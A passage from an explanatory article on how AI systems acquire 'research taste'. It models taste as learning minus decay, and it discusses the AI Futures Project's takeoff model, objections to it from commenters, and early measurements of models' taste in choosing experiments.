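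The stock stops growing when learning equals loss, or ηr = δS, which gives a steady state of S = ηr/δ. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier count led or watched 220 projects in 20 years, or 11 a year. If each project teaches one unit of taste and δ is 0.25, so that a lesson loses about 22% of its value in a year, the stock levels off at 44, and a beginner reaches 90% of that level in about nine years. If δ is 0.5, the stock levels off at 22, and reaching 90% takes less than five years.

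So in a fast-moving field, someone with 20 years of experience may have little more usable taste than someone with five. This fits the flat later careers of many scientists. But the equation also predicts that taste rises clearly over the first few years, and Sinatra and colleagues did not find such a rise in physicists' citations.

Only the product of η and r affects the stock. A machine that sees ten times as many outcomes as the researcher but learns a tenth as much from each therefore has the same taste as the researcher at every stage.

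| Learner | Outcomes per year (r) | Learning per outcome (η) | Rate of loss (δ) | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 44 |
| Ten times the outcomes, a tenth of the learning | 110 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 44 |
| 100 times the outcomes, a tenth of the learning | 1,100 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 440 |
| The same, with lessons that go stale twice as fast | 1,100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 220 |

An archive of old experiments gives a one-time boost that fades. At δ = 0.5, half of it is gone in 17 months and about 92% in five years. Sourbut accepts that an AI could absorb a field's textbooks and interviews with its experts, but expects the benefit to be limited for this reason, though he doesn't know how limited. A company that wants to stay ahead needs a steady supply of new outcomes, which costs far more than buying an archive once.

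Running more experiments may also make taste go out of date faster, because discoveries change the field. Suppose δ is 0.14 plus 0.01 for each outcome the machine sees per year. With η = 1, the machine's stock of taste levels off at 44 if it sees 11 outcomes a year and at 89 if it sees 110. However many outcomes it sees, its stock stays below 100. But the same δ applies to its human colleagues, because they work in the same field. If they still see 11 outcomes a year while the machine sees 110, their stock falls to about 9, so the machine keeps its tenfold lead.

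An opposite effect could favour the machine even more. A learner with better taste chooses more informative experiments, so η may rise as the stock grows. If each unit of taste added 0.01 to η while δ stayed at 0.25, the taste of a learner who saw more than 25 outcomes a year would never level off. Nobody has measured either effect, and they could roughly cancel out.

Sourbut points out that experiments run in parallel are worth less than the same number run one after another, because none can build on the results of the others. In the earlier example of a learning rate that might fail at any of 1,024 values, ten runs in sequence find the limit, while ten evenly spaced runs at the same time would leave about 93 candidates. A thousand copies that all experiment at once would therefore learn less than the number of runs suggests.

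### Taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates an AI's research taste from its general capability, without counting the outcomes it has seen. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards. In the model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the top one-in-a-thousand level has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The one-in-a-thousand researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53.

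An AI system's position on this scale depends on effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Each doubling of effective compute moves the AI up by the same number of standard deviations. Once the AI is better than some human researchers, it replaces them, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. In the model, the company's research effort is its taste multiplied by the number of experiments it can run, adjusted for diminishing returns.

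Eli Lifland explained the reasoning behind this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026. Like the group's earlier forecast, the model treats better taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, whereas he recalled that even unlimited coding would speed up research in the model only about fifteenfold. He therefore expects taste to be the main cause if AI progress becomes explosive.

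Whether it does depends on two numbers in the model, M and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes taste 10^M times better, but the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If M is larger than β, taste improves faster than the work gets harder, and progress accelerates even without more chips. With the model's median settings, M is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so a tenfold gain makes taste 1.8 times better, while the next one needs 2.1 times as much accumulated research. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. But the uncertainty is wide, and M is larger than β in 38% of simulations.

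### Fiftyfold taste

One commenter on the model asked whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. The figure comes from treating nine standard deviations as three times the top researcher's lead over the median, which gives 3.7³, or about 51. If the top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the result is about 45. The question matters because the model's milestone for a superintelligent AI researcher is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median.

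One of the model's authors replied that it also includes limits on taste, so growth eventually becomes slower than exponential, but he thought the exponential was a good approximation within the human range. He cited a survey of 12 people, which he said to treat with great caution. It suggested that taste rises by about the same factor per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. This supports the shape of the curve up to 3.7. No survey of human researchers can show what happens at 50, because nobody has worked with a colleague that good.

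The commenter also questioned averaging taste across the company, since the best people set directions for everyone else. In the model, a company with no AI has an average taste of only about 1.09. The author agreed that something other than an average would be better and said the team had run out of time to change it. A more faithful version would need to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. The model also leaves out any benefit from combining human taste with AI taste, so it omits most of what would make an organisation's judgement better than its typical member's.

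### Experience or general capability

Sourbut made a more basic objection to the model, commenting that taste comes from looking at the world and getting a feel for which experiments will be informative, and isn't a generic quantity. On this view, a more capable system still needs experience in each new area, and its taste keeps going out of date as research moves on. Another reader asked whether taste in the model improves faster when people run more experiments, or only when effective compute grows. According to the discussion, only effective compute affects the AI's taste.

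None of the authors had replied to Sourbut there by June 2026. In the August interview, Lifland's account still went directly from software efficiency to taste. He said the team estimates the link from surveys on how much researchers differ and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Sourbut's objection remains open, since Lifland also said that how fast AI gains taste as it becomes more capable "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". He suggested testing how well models predict experiments.

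The two views may be compatible. A more capable model may learn more from each outcome, which raises η, and more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, which raises r. Taste would then grow with effective compute even if all of it came from experience, and M would summarise how η, r and δ change together. But the history of other fields is a doubtful guide to M, because AI in those fields could often practise cheaply or learn from plentiful human examples, and neither is possible in frontier-scale research.

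Recent measurements give some support to the AI Futures Project, since models' taste has been rising quickly on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. If the experts on those tasks are like the forecasting model's median researcher, the best AI's score of 2.3 times the expert baseline is about two standard deviations above the median. With Kokotajlo's settings, the forecasting model predicted that AI would only reach the median in about May 2030. Either taste is improving much faster than he assumed, or the eight small tasks measure an easier part of it. Experience could still be the cause of the rise, since developers may have trained the newer models on records of research.

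Models' taste in choosing safety research has improved less clearly. On *TASTE*, the set of paired proposals described earlier, Anthropic found that almost all models scored close to chance, whatever their release date. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. Anthropic found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

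The OLMo3 test by Wang and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of capability and experience. Both mattered a great deal. Models without records differed widely in performance, but even the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Both views are therefore partly right for small experiments, though the test doesn't show how soon the records would become outdated.

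The dispute affects forecasts of how fast AI will progress more than forecasts of whether it will automate AI research at all. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. The commenter who raised the question about fiftyfold taste later built a simpler model, with 8 parameters instead of 33, for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. That model, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. The commenter suspects that current trends in compute and automation would produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste, though later than in the AI Futures Project's fast scenarios, which reach superintelligence by about mid-2031.
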